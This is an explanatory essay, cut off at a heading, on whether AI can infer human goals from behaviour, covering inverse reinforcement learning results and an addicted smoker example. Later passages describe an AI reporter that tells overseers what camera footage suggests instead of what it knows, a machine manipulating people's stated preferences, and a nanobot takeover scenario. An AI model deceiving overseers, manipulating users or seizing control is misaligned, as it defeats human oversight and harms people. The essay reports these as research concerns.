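Even an observer who knows a person's beliefs can infer the opposite of their goal and still predict their behaviour equally well. In the earlier example, with β = 1, the noisy-choice rule predicted that a man who wanted fruit would walk to the shop with probability 0.731. A second model gives the same probability if it reverses the sign of every reward and assumes that he tends to choose the worse option, with probabilities proportional to exp(−βQ) instead of exp(βQ).

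| | Likes fruit, tends to choose the better option | Dislikes fruit, tends to choose the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Value of walking to get fruit | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| Value of taking cake | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that he gets fruit | e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.731 | e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.731 |
| The same, if the fruit is next to the cake | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| The same, if the walk counts three times as much | 0.269 | 0.269 |
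| Value to him of a helper bringing fruit | 2 | −2 |

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so both accounts always give the same predictions. An observer who starts by giving them equal probability will still consider them equally likely after a million observations. For that observer, bringing the man fruit has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, and so does keeping it from him.

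Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour is compatible with any goal at all, not just the reverse of the obvious one. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is:

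For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone rules out no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in one line and call the proof trivial. Whatever the reward function R is, a planner that ignores it and always returns the person's policy π fits the behaviour. An observer therefore needs some view about which planners are likely before they can learn anything about R. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

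They also use an earlier result about how badly a helper can do because of this ignorance. Suppose the helper must fetch one of two snacks, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the man. Fetching the wrong one can leave him up to 2 units worse off than fetching the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better. In general, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

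The complete policy even includes what people would do after being drugged or manipulated. If an advert makes a man buy something he had no interest in, he may now want it and be competently getting it, or the advert may have overridden his wants without changing them. Both explanations fit everything he does, but the advertiser has wronged him only if the second is true.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

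Results like this first theorem usually have an easy answer, which is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them both. They then give three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be. For a man who always walks to the shop for fruit, they would be:

- He wants nothing, and his planner sends him to the shop regardless.
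- He gets 1 unit of reward for doing whatever his policy dictates and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He loses 1 unit for doing whatever his policy dictates, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The reward for doing what the policy dictates is Christiano's trick again. To see why these pairs are simple, write K for the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a compatible pair (p, R) can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a little extra code. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the absurd pairs with a little more. So

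K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is the cost of a few basic operations, such as looping through the available actions to find the best one. A sensible account of the man could be simpler than the absurd ones by at most c bits.

This assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which those operations are short. Someone could rig a language so that the single symbol 0 stood for the correct account of human wants, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that would exclude it. If every extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, being ten bits shorter makes the sensible account about a thousand times more probable. But such an advantage over the reversed pair would come only from the choice of notation. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes two extra minus signs, and in a language that records costs instead of rewards, the opposite might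 be the shorter one.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the man who wants nothing, because his planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each absurd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but not a combination that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

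Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture something stronger, that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how biased people are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions they are asked. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years, but nobody has found a simple way to infer wants from behaviour.

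These arguments show that a sensible account would be complicated, but not that it would be more complicated than the alternatives. All three absurd pairs contain the man's whole policy, and the shortest way to write down that policy might be to describe what he wants and how he plans. In that case, a search for the shortest program would find the sensible account first. Christiano expects the best model to describe mental processes directly, which counts against this, but his view is a guess about how brains work, and the theorem can't confirm it.

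### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how a person turns wants into actions, as the all-zero reward function showed. But this ambiguity is milder, and much of it doesn't affect what a helper should do.

Cao and colleagues worked out its extent for a demonstrator who gets a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which leads to a form of the noisy-choice rule. Pick any number v(s) for each state s. Then exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of being in each state:

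R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′

Here the reward depends on the action as well as the state, and λ, the size of the bonus, is 1/β. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards. An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the observer sees only the combined effect.

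Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, under the noisy-choice rule, a person's choices leave their rewards undetermined in two ways when rewards can also depend on the next state. One is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at the shop and 0 everywhere else. The man then gets a bonus of 9 for arriving at the shop and loses 10 when he leaves one step later. Discounted by 0.9, that loss is worth 9 when he arrives, so it cancels the bonus. Nobody can tell from his choices whether his rewards include this bonus and loss, but a helper doesn't need to know, because they don't change which plans are best for him.

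Behaviour also leaves open how reward is divided between an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a vending machine gives fruit or cake with equal probability, and the man uses it 73.1% of the time and otherwise walks away. If walking away is worth 0 and β = 1, using the machine must be worth 1 to him on average. Fruit could be worth 2 and cake 0, or the other way round, or fruit could be worth 100 and cake −98. If a helper fills the machine with only fruit, using it will be worth 2, 0 or 100. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a learned reward function can be arbitrarily wrong about that action's average reward there.

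More varied observations can fix this. Suppose a second machine gives fruit 80% of the time, and the man uses it on 83.2% of occasions. Using it must then be worth 1.6 to him on average, and the only values that fit both machines are 2 for fruit and 0 for cake. Similarly, Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two suitable discount factors, determines those rewards up to a constant. But the reversed man, who dislikes fruit and tends to choose the worse option, would use each machine exactly as often as the first man does. Armstrong and Mindermann emphasise that watching someone in more environments need not resolve the ambiguity that comes from an unknown planner.

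| What behaviour leaves open | Would it change what a helper should do? |
|---|---|
| Adding the same constant to every reward | No |
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, if β is unknown | Not for one person, but it matters when weighing one person's wants against another's |
| Potential shaping | No, if the helper uses the person's discount factor |
| How reward divides between chance outcomes | Yes, once the helper can change the odds |
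| Whether the person wants something or wants the reverse and plans badly | Yes, completely |
| Whether the person wants anything at all | Yes, because otherwise there is nothing to help with |

Mistakes can be useful to an observer who knows the planner. If someone always chooses fruit, the observer learns only that he prefers it, but if he chooses it 73.1% of the time, the observer can also work out how strongly. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in his choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to people who don't discount the future at a constant rate, perhaps including a smoker who resolves to quit every evening and gives in every morning. These results all require a correct model of how wants lead to behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability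 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider that relationship practically impossible to capture fully with a simple model.

### Three replies

People routinely infer one another's goals, and they usually agree about them. A waiter assumes that a customer who orders soup wants it, not that the customer is trying to avoid soup and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether machines can infer goals, but shows that they would need such assumptions too.

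Behaviour data include people's judgements about wants, such as "he didn't mean it" or "if I had any sense I'd be at the gym". A good predictor could learn to make the same judgements. But treating those remarks as evidence of what people want, rather than as more behaviour to explain, requires an assumption. If the man really did tend to choose the worse option, that tendency could explain why he asks for fruit as well as why he walks to the shop for it.

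A second reply is that very modest assumptions rule out the absurd accounts. If we assume that everyone wants something and that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can reject the accounts in which the man dislikes fruit or wants nothing. This is convincing against total reversal, but it helps much less with reversals confined to one part of life. A woman who buys cigarettes at the kiosk may plan well everywhere and want to smoke, or she may plan well everywhere except at the kiosk, where she usually fails to do what she wants. Both accounts satisfy the assumptions. A helper is far more likely to have to choose between accounts like these than to wonder whether someone secretly hates everything he pursues.

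The third reply is that the argument proves too much, because all of science faces the same problem. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. They could instead start with a void and a law under which everything we observe then happens, or put all of history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. These explanations fit every observation, yet few people conclude that physicists can't discover laws of nature.

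That is a good objection to the view that the mere existence of absurd alternatives is fatal. But rival theories in physics usually predict different results for some possible experiment, so physicists can run it to choose between them. The rival accounts of the smoker predict the same results for every possible experiment on her behaviour, because her complete policy already includes all the results. If two physical theories made all the same predictions, engineers could use either one to build a bridge. But a helper who picks the wrong account of the smoker may spend years making it easier for her to do something she wants to stop.

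### Is there a fact to find?

Even if there is a fact about what a person wants, their behaviour might not determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has taken his confidence to mean that his hand is stronger. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites.

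Her behaviour in other hands might separate these explanations, if we assume she plans sensibly. But they also differ in the calculation she performed, so someone who could follow her thinking might be able to tell which is right. Cannell was optimistic about this approach because he considered reinforcement learning the most successful overall theory of the brain. If he is right, the brain may contain something that works like a reward function. Christiano said he would be very surprised to find a separate part of the brain that implemented a person's utility function. He thought cognitive science was more likely to show that the "question wasn't well defined" than to solve the easy goal inference problem.

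Some philosophers would not expect to find wants as separate parts of the brain. Daniel Dennett argued that we attribute beliefs and desires to people because it lets us predict their behaviour well. On that view, if two accounts of the smoker predict her behaviour equally well in every situation, there may be nothing more to discover about which is true.

The answer may differ from one want to another. On any sensible account of what the smoker wants, she doesn't want to burn her hand on the stove, so a helper can act on that without settling the philosophical question. The accounts differ on whether she wants to smoke. A complete map of her brain might show which process produces the craving, which produces the resolution to quit, and how the two determine whether she smokes. That would explain her behaviour better than any table of her actions could, but someone would still have to decide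 whether the craving is something she wants or something that stops her getting what she wants.

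## What assumptions or evidence can separate goals from mistakes?

The smoker's behaviour is compatible with any goal, so an observer needs more than a record of it to tell whether she wants to quit. The observer could add an assumption about how people go wrong, for instance that they give in to temptation, or another kind of evidence, such as her brain activity or what she says she regrets.

### Writing in temptation

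Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods treat mistakes as random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) added two specific kinds of mistake: acting on false beliefs and abandoning earlier plans. One of their examples is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still get her values wrong.

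*Hyperbolic discounting* represents temptation by dividing the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a smoker will pass a kiosk where buying cigarettes is worth 3 to her immediately, while walking on is worth 5 to her health one step later. At dinner the night before, one step before the kiosk, she values walking on at about 1.67 and the cigarettes at 1.5, so she plans to walk on. At the kiosk, she values walking on at 2.5 and the cigarettes at 3, so she buys them.

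| | Value of cigarettes | Value of better health | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At dinner | 3/2 = 1.5 | 5/3 = 1.67 | Walking on |
| At the kiosk | 3/1 = 3 | 5/2 = 2.5 | Buying |

At dinner she resolves to quit, and in the morning she buys cigarettes, although neither her tastes nor her information has changed. An ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal. She would compare 3 with 5γ at the kiosk and 3γ with 5γ² at dinner, so she would prefer the same option both times.

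People who foresee such a reversal can act to prevent it. In Evans and colleagues' test, characters walk around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. Beth has similar tastes and knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Similarly, the smoker might walk an extra street to avoid the kiosk. Someone who simply wanted to smoke would have no reason to do that, so the detour is evidence about her goal.

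The program uses Bayes' theorem to work out which of many possible characters, with different tastes, beliefs and levels of impatience, fit the recorded walks. One character ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the long way round. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this character preferred the café. A version that didn't account for temptation inferred that the character preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so it isn't clear that most people would agree with the program.

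People's explanations also depended on what they already knew. A group of 120 had seen the character go to the café on earlier occasions, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for why the character ended up at the donut shop. Smaller groups without that background more often suggested a plain preference or a false belief, for example that the character might not have known a nearer donut shop was open.

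Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than human opinion for judging such programs. The equations don't provide one. In them, the undiscounted values, 5 for health and 3 for cigarettes, represent what the smoker wants, but someone who trusts her judgement at the kiosk more than her resolutions at dinner could keep the same equations and call the resolutions the mistake.

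### Plans that fail

People also make mistakes because they can't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze game in which each key opens one door and then disappears. One player who wants the blue gem uses the first key to get closer to it, without noticing that the route needs two more keys. The player can then no longer reach the gem. Earlier methods that assumed players could always reach their goals could not infer what such a player wanted.

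Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that a player examines a limited number of possible moves, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. Their program keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After every move it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and it extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it. This saves a lot of computation, because the program doesn't have to find the best way of reaching every possible goal in advance.

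In a pilot study, eight people watched ten recorded games and judged at intervals which gem the player wanted. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a method that used the noisy-choice rule. When a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, people revised their judgements about the goal, and the program's probabilities changed too. The noisy-choice method's probabilities changed less readily, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly likely accident.

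The researchers also tested the program on games played by five real people. Three quarters of the way through, it identified the right gem out of three in 79% of games. In a different game, where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it identified the right word in 73% of games. So the error model doesn't have to match human planning exactly. But accuracy in the word game fell to 43% when simulated players used a much cruder estimate of how close they were to finishing.

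These tests involved between three and 20 possible goals, and the researchers listed all of them in advance. Limited foresight also doesn't explain some mistakes. It can explain why a player runs out of keys, but the smoker knows what will happen if she buys a packet. A program that attributes mistakes only to limited foresight would still conclude that she wants to smoke.

### When the error model is wrong

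An observer who knows how a person's choices are biased can sometimes learn more about that person's goals than about a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person can try for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the move doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer has to know about the optimism to interpret this correctly. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random error can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial guess.

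In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that the noisy-choice rule can be wrong about a person's mistakes in many ways and still lead to a reward function with the right best actions. This holds if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally. The mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. If the smoker wants to quit, she violates the first condition at the kiosk, where she takes the worse action nine times in ten.

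Ranking every possible policy correctly is much harder than finding the best one. The noisy-choice rule can do it only if any error is in β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option. A wrong β greatly affected the conclusion from the man's single choice of fruit. But if the observer knows his complete policy, a wrong β only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking. The older assumption that people behave optimally allows no error.

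Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of people is good enough to infer their goals. They proved that it can fail in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions and any model of the demonstrator, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very different from the one the observer infers. The proof uses a demonstrator biased towards precisely the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

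Their second result is more encouraging. Suppose that numbers θ* describe the demonstrator's true rewards, and the observer infers θ instead. Under a further condition,

average of ‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers, averaged over the recordings the observer might receive. D measures how much the assumed behaviour differs from the real behaviour in the situations the demonstrator encounters, and c is a positive constant that depends on the condition. Halving the error in the model of the person therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards. The condition roughly means that if a man already prefers fruit to cake, making fruit more rewarding never makes him switch to cake. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where the condition fails, but many natural biases seemed to satisfy it in their experiments.

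They tested this with Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. They recorded ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. An observer then tried to infer the pad's location from the imitator's behaviour. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate. However, the observer only had to infer one number, the pad's location. It was already given that players wanted to land on the pad, so it could never conclude that they were trying to avoid it.

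Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between reward values. If one person values fruit at 0.01 and cake at 0, and another has the values reversed, the distance between their reward functions is tiny although their preferences are opposite. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, an assumption that is usually false. Their own measure depends on how two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and can't exceed 1.

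In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong reward function. Two years later they proved that even the smallest error in the discount factor, or in the observer's model of how actions affect the world, can produce a reward function about 0.5 away from the true one on their scale, a distance they consider very large.

The bonuses and losses of potential shaping cancel out at only one discount factor. Suppose the man who walks to the shop has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer could infer a reward function that fits his choices but also gives him 9,100 for arriving at the shop and takes away 10,000 when he leaves one step later. These cancel out at 0.91, but at 0.9 the loss is worth only 9,000 when he arrives. A helper who later learned the correct factor but kept the inferred rewards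 would believe that every visit was worth an extra 100 to him, and might keep sending him there.

A sensible program would probably avoid giving the shop such enormous rewards when nothing in the records supports them. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may help, but only if the true one remains among them. This is easier to ensure for a landing pad than for everything a person cares about. Hong and colleagues' results give good reason to expect that better models of people will help with narrow goals, where researchers already know most of what the person wants. For ambitious goals, a model could keep improving without any guarantee that the inferred goal was close to the real one.

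### Learning the mistakes from data

If researchers can't write down every human bias, they could try to learn the biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that explains all mistakes by impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

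Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a maze and a set of rewards and returning a policy. They had to assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar mazes. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who reliably pursues the opposite of their goal also plans consistently. They therefore tried two further assumptions:

- The researchers know the demonstrator's rewards in some mazes. They use these to learn the planner, then use the planner to infer the rewards in other mazes.
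- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The researchers first train the network to plan perfectly, then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

The demonstrators were programs, some flawless and others impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Half of them also made random errors. The researchers gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured how much of the available true reward it earned. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the planner earned 89.5% when the rewards in some mazes were known and 86.4% when the demonstrators were assumed to be near-optimal. It earned 79.7% when the networks simply assumed random errors and 67.0% when they assumed no errors.

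Learning helped most when demonstrators were both impatient and noisy. When the rewards in some mazes were known, the rewards inferred for the two demonstrators of this kind were good enough to earn over 98%. Without any known rewards, learning earned roughly 76%, about the same as assuming random errors.

The results for the flawless demonstrator show how much a method's ability to predict behaviour can differ from its ability to infer goals. The last column below shows whether each method could predict the demonstrator's moves after the researchers changed the walls of the mazes.

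| Method | True reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes near-perfect behaviour | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, with known rewards in some mazes | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, starting from near-optimal behaviour | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method with the fewest assumptions predicted moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner inferred excellent rewards but predicted moves badly, partly because several moves were often equally good. Anyone choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with worse rewards. Christiano had expected something like this in 2015, when he argued that the best predictive model needn't put human values in the part labelled "utility function".

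The exact planner did so well because its assumption about this demonstrator was true. When the demonstrator made random errors, the rewards inferred by the same planner earned only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines will need some combination of learned and assumed biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

To learn a real person's biases in this way, researchers would need tasks in which they already know what the person wants. Games or paid experiments could provide these, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Researchers who study the smoker's mistakes at chess may therefore not learn much about her mistakes at the kiosk.

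### Using the structure of the brain

Knowledge of the brain could rule out some accounts of her, even without known goals. Cannell's second version, for example, limited the world model to the complexity of the cortex. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also set a limit, in their case on planning, but they based it on how much search seems plausible rather than on brain measurements.

Neuroscience partly supports both Cannell's hope of finding a reward system in the brain and Christiano's doubt that the brain has a separable utility function. The brain has circuits that specialise in reward, but they don't all do the same thing. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who study motivation at the University of Michigan, found that rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food but still showed signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. In their theory of addiction, drugs strengthen the system behind craving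 without becoming more enjoyable.

If that is right, brain scans could show that the smoker craves cigarettes much more than she enjoys them, which would be evidence against the simple explanation that she buys them for pleasure. But neither craving nor enjoyment is the same as her considered wish to quit, so a machine whose utility function copied her craving system would buy cigarettes.

### Watching the same person elsewhere

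An easier way to get evidence is to change the situation and watch again. This can't rule out every rival explanation of the smoker's behaviour, but if an observer assumes that only certain kinds of mistakes are likely, most of the remaining explanations make different predictions.

For example, the kiosk could let customers order at dinner for the next morning. The impatient smoker in the table above would decline, because at dinner she would rather walk past the kiosk in the morning, while someone who simply wanted to smoke would order. If a customer declines every evening and still buys every morning, temptation becomes much more plausible than a steady desire for cigarettes. But the observer can only reach this conclusion if temptation was on the list of possible mistakes from the start. If the list contained only random noise, the same customer would look unusually erratic at dinner.

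Changing the situation can also mislead an observer, because people learn from experience. A newcomer to a city may take a slow route for weeks without preferring it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. In one version, the learner has *no regret*, meaning that their average shortfall compared with the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. In the other, their behaviour gradually approaches the noisy-choice rule. The paper proves that some methods of inferring preferences have guarantees in these cases, and that for others no guarantee is possible.

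This extends IRL to people who start out making systematic mistakes, if they eventually stop. A driver who tries different routes to work might fit that description, but the smoker may not, because she could repeat the same morning for 20 years without getting closer to what she wants.

### Asking her

The easiest way to learn whether a smoker wants to quit is usually to ask her. She can say why she bought a packet this morning, whether she regrets it, and what she would like a friend to do next time, which her purchases don't reveal. But she might tell her doctor that she wants to quit only to end the conversation, so an observer needs an error model for what she says as well as for what she does.

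Christiano described how this could work in the comments on a post by Stuart Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. The designer writes a model in which a person's preferences influence what the person says. The machine then treats each statement as evidence about those preferences and doesn't have to assume it is true. In an example from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, a machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't, and they report their preference correctly 80% of the time.

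Before anyone says anything, giving the person heroin has an expected value of

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

so the machine doesn't do it. If the person says they like heroin, the probability that they do rises to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

and the expected value becomes positive, at about 2.3.

Armstrong worried that a machine might force people to say whatever suited it. Taylor's machine has no reason to do that, because its model assumes that preferences are fixed in advance and that giving someone heroin doesn't change what they say. That assumption is false for heroin. Taylor agreed that if the machine had already made someone like the drug, it would treat their requests for more as confirmation that they wanted it. Armstrong gave a simpler example, in which someone holds a person at gunpoint and demands that they say they are perfectly happy. A sensible model would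 conclude that the person was lying, but one that assumes people are always rational would conclude that they enjoyed being threatened.

Christiano said he couldn't construct a Bayesian machine that manipulated people in the way Armstrong feared, unless its designers let its actions influence the preferences it was trying to learn. He also accepted that it is very difficult to specify how observations depend on preferences. Most of that difficulty lies in setting the figure that Taylor's example puts at 80%. For the smoker, that figure would have to depend on who was asking, what she thought they wanted to hear, and how long ago she last smoked.

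### A concept that a model may already have

A system trained on enough text might not need anyone to write this model of speech. Novels, advice columns and court records are full of judgements about what people really want and when to discount what they say. Their writers rely on the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described, so a system that learned to predict such writing could pick up those assumptions.

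John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, developed a version of this idea in his 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*. He suggested that human values may be a *natural abstraction*, a summary of many details that is so useful for prediction that very different learners will tend to discover it. "Tree" is a plausible example, since someone who recognises a tree can predict a lot about it without knowing the position of every leaf. If a system learns a concept of what people want while learning to predict the world, a little labelled feedback might be enough to pick out that concept. Sotala had considered a similar hypothesis about shared concepts in 2015.

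GPT-4's success on the hinting tests gives the idea some support, although any competent reader would recognise the goals in those stories. Addiction is a harder case, because writers use "want" for cravings, plans and considered wishes, and they disagree about which of these matters most in an addict. A model trained on their work might have learned several concepts of wanting, and nothing would show which one a helper should use.

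Training on labelled feedback may also teach an AI the wrong concept. Suppose people read case histories and mark whether each person wanted to quit smoking, but they occasionally make the same mistake, such as believing anyone who cries. Training for accuracy would then favour predicting what the labellers would write, which matches every label, over predicting what each person wanted, which matches only most of them. More labels of the same kind would only strengthen this effect.

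### Reading the concept out

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, published a report on this problem called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The people watching the screen would still see a diamond, but the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, because that helps it predict other things.

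The obvious solution is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the AI's internal calculations. People ask "Is the diamond in the vault?" in cases where they can check, and training rewards correct answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A *direct translator* finds what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage and gives that answer.

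The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the footage has fooled people, and those cases can't appear in the training data if nobody can label them correctly. Preferring simple reporters doesn't reliably help, because the AI might represent the world in a way that is very hard to translate into human terms, while the human simulator needs only a model of how people interpret pictures. The report considers a series of training methods designed to favour the direct translator and describes a possible AI for which each would fail. These are worst cases, so they don't show that the methods would fail on the systems developers build.

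A system that has read the smoker's messages could present the same problem. It might have worked out that she talks about quitting only to please her friends, because knowing this helps it predict what she does when they're away. If its developers ask whether she wants to quit, a direct translator would say no, but a human simulator would say yes, because a labeller would conclude that from the same messages.

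The vault is an easier case than the smoker in one respect, because whether the diamond is there has a clear answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu concentrate on questions of that kind. If the smoker is divided, the system might predict her behaviour accurately by tracking her craving, her resolutions and her wish to please her friends, without representing any overall fact about what she wants, in which case even a perfect translator would have no single goal to report.

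## Is understanding human goals easier than building nanotechnology?

Whether learning human goals is easier than building molecular nanotechnology depends on what each task requires. It may seem odd to doubt that an advanced AI, which people expect to build new materials atom by atom, could work out whether a smoker wants to quit, but this assumes that nanotechnology is the harder task.

### Building things atom by atom

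In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they wanted. Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules mix and collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules in position, so that each reaction happened at a chosen place. He called such a machine an *assembler*. In principle, it could build stiff parts out of diamond-like material and use them to make more machines, including copies of itself.

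Even a small error rate would ruin such parts. If each atom lands in the right place 999 times in 1,000, a part made of 10,000 atoms comes out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. An assembler would have to be much more accurate than that, or find and repair its mistakes, as living cells do when they copy DNA.

In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used a microscope tip to drag 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". According to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, President Clinton quoted Feynman's question in January 2000 when he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with an initial $500 million. Most of that money went to small-scale chemistry, materials and electronics rather than to assemblers. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that assemblers couldn't work because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to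 place single atoms. Drexler replied that enzymes already position molecules without fingers. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing might become.

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler, a machine that builds other machines. Researchers can move and bond single atoms on very clean surfaces, fold DNA into chosen shapes, and design new proteins, but these techniques are not yet enough to build an assembler.

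Nanotechnology appeals to writers on AI partly because it seems physically possible, since living cells already work by molecular machinery. Human engineers have also failed at it for 40 years, so a machine that succeeded would have abilities well beyond theirs. It could also let a machine do without people. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist's review of the field, notes that some people who worry about human extinction expect a hostile AI to use nanotechnology. In the scenario usually credited to Yudkowsky, an AI with only internet access gets someone to make the first self-copying nanobots, then uses them to replace everything it needed humans for.

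### Who compares the two tasks

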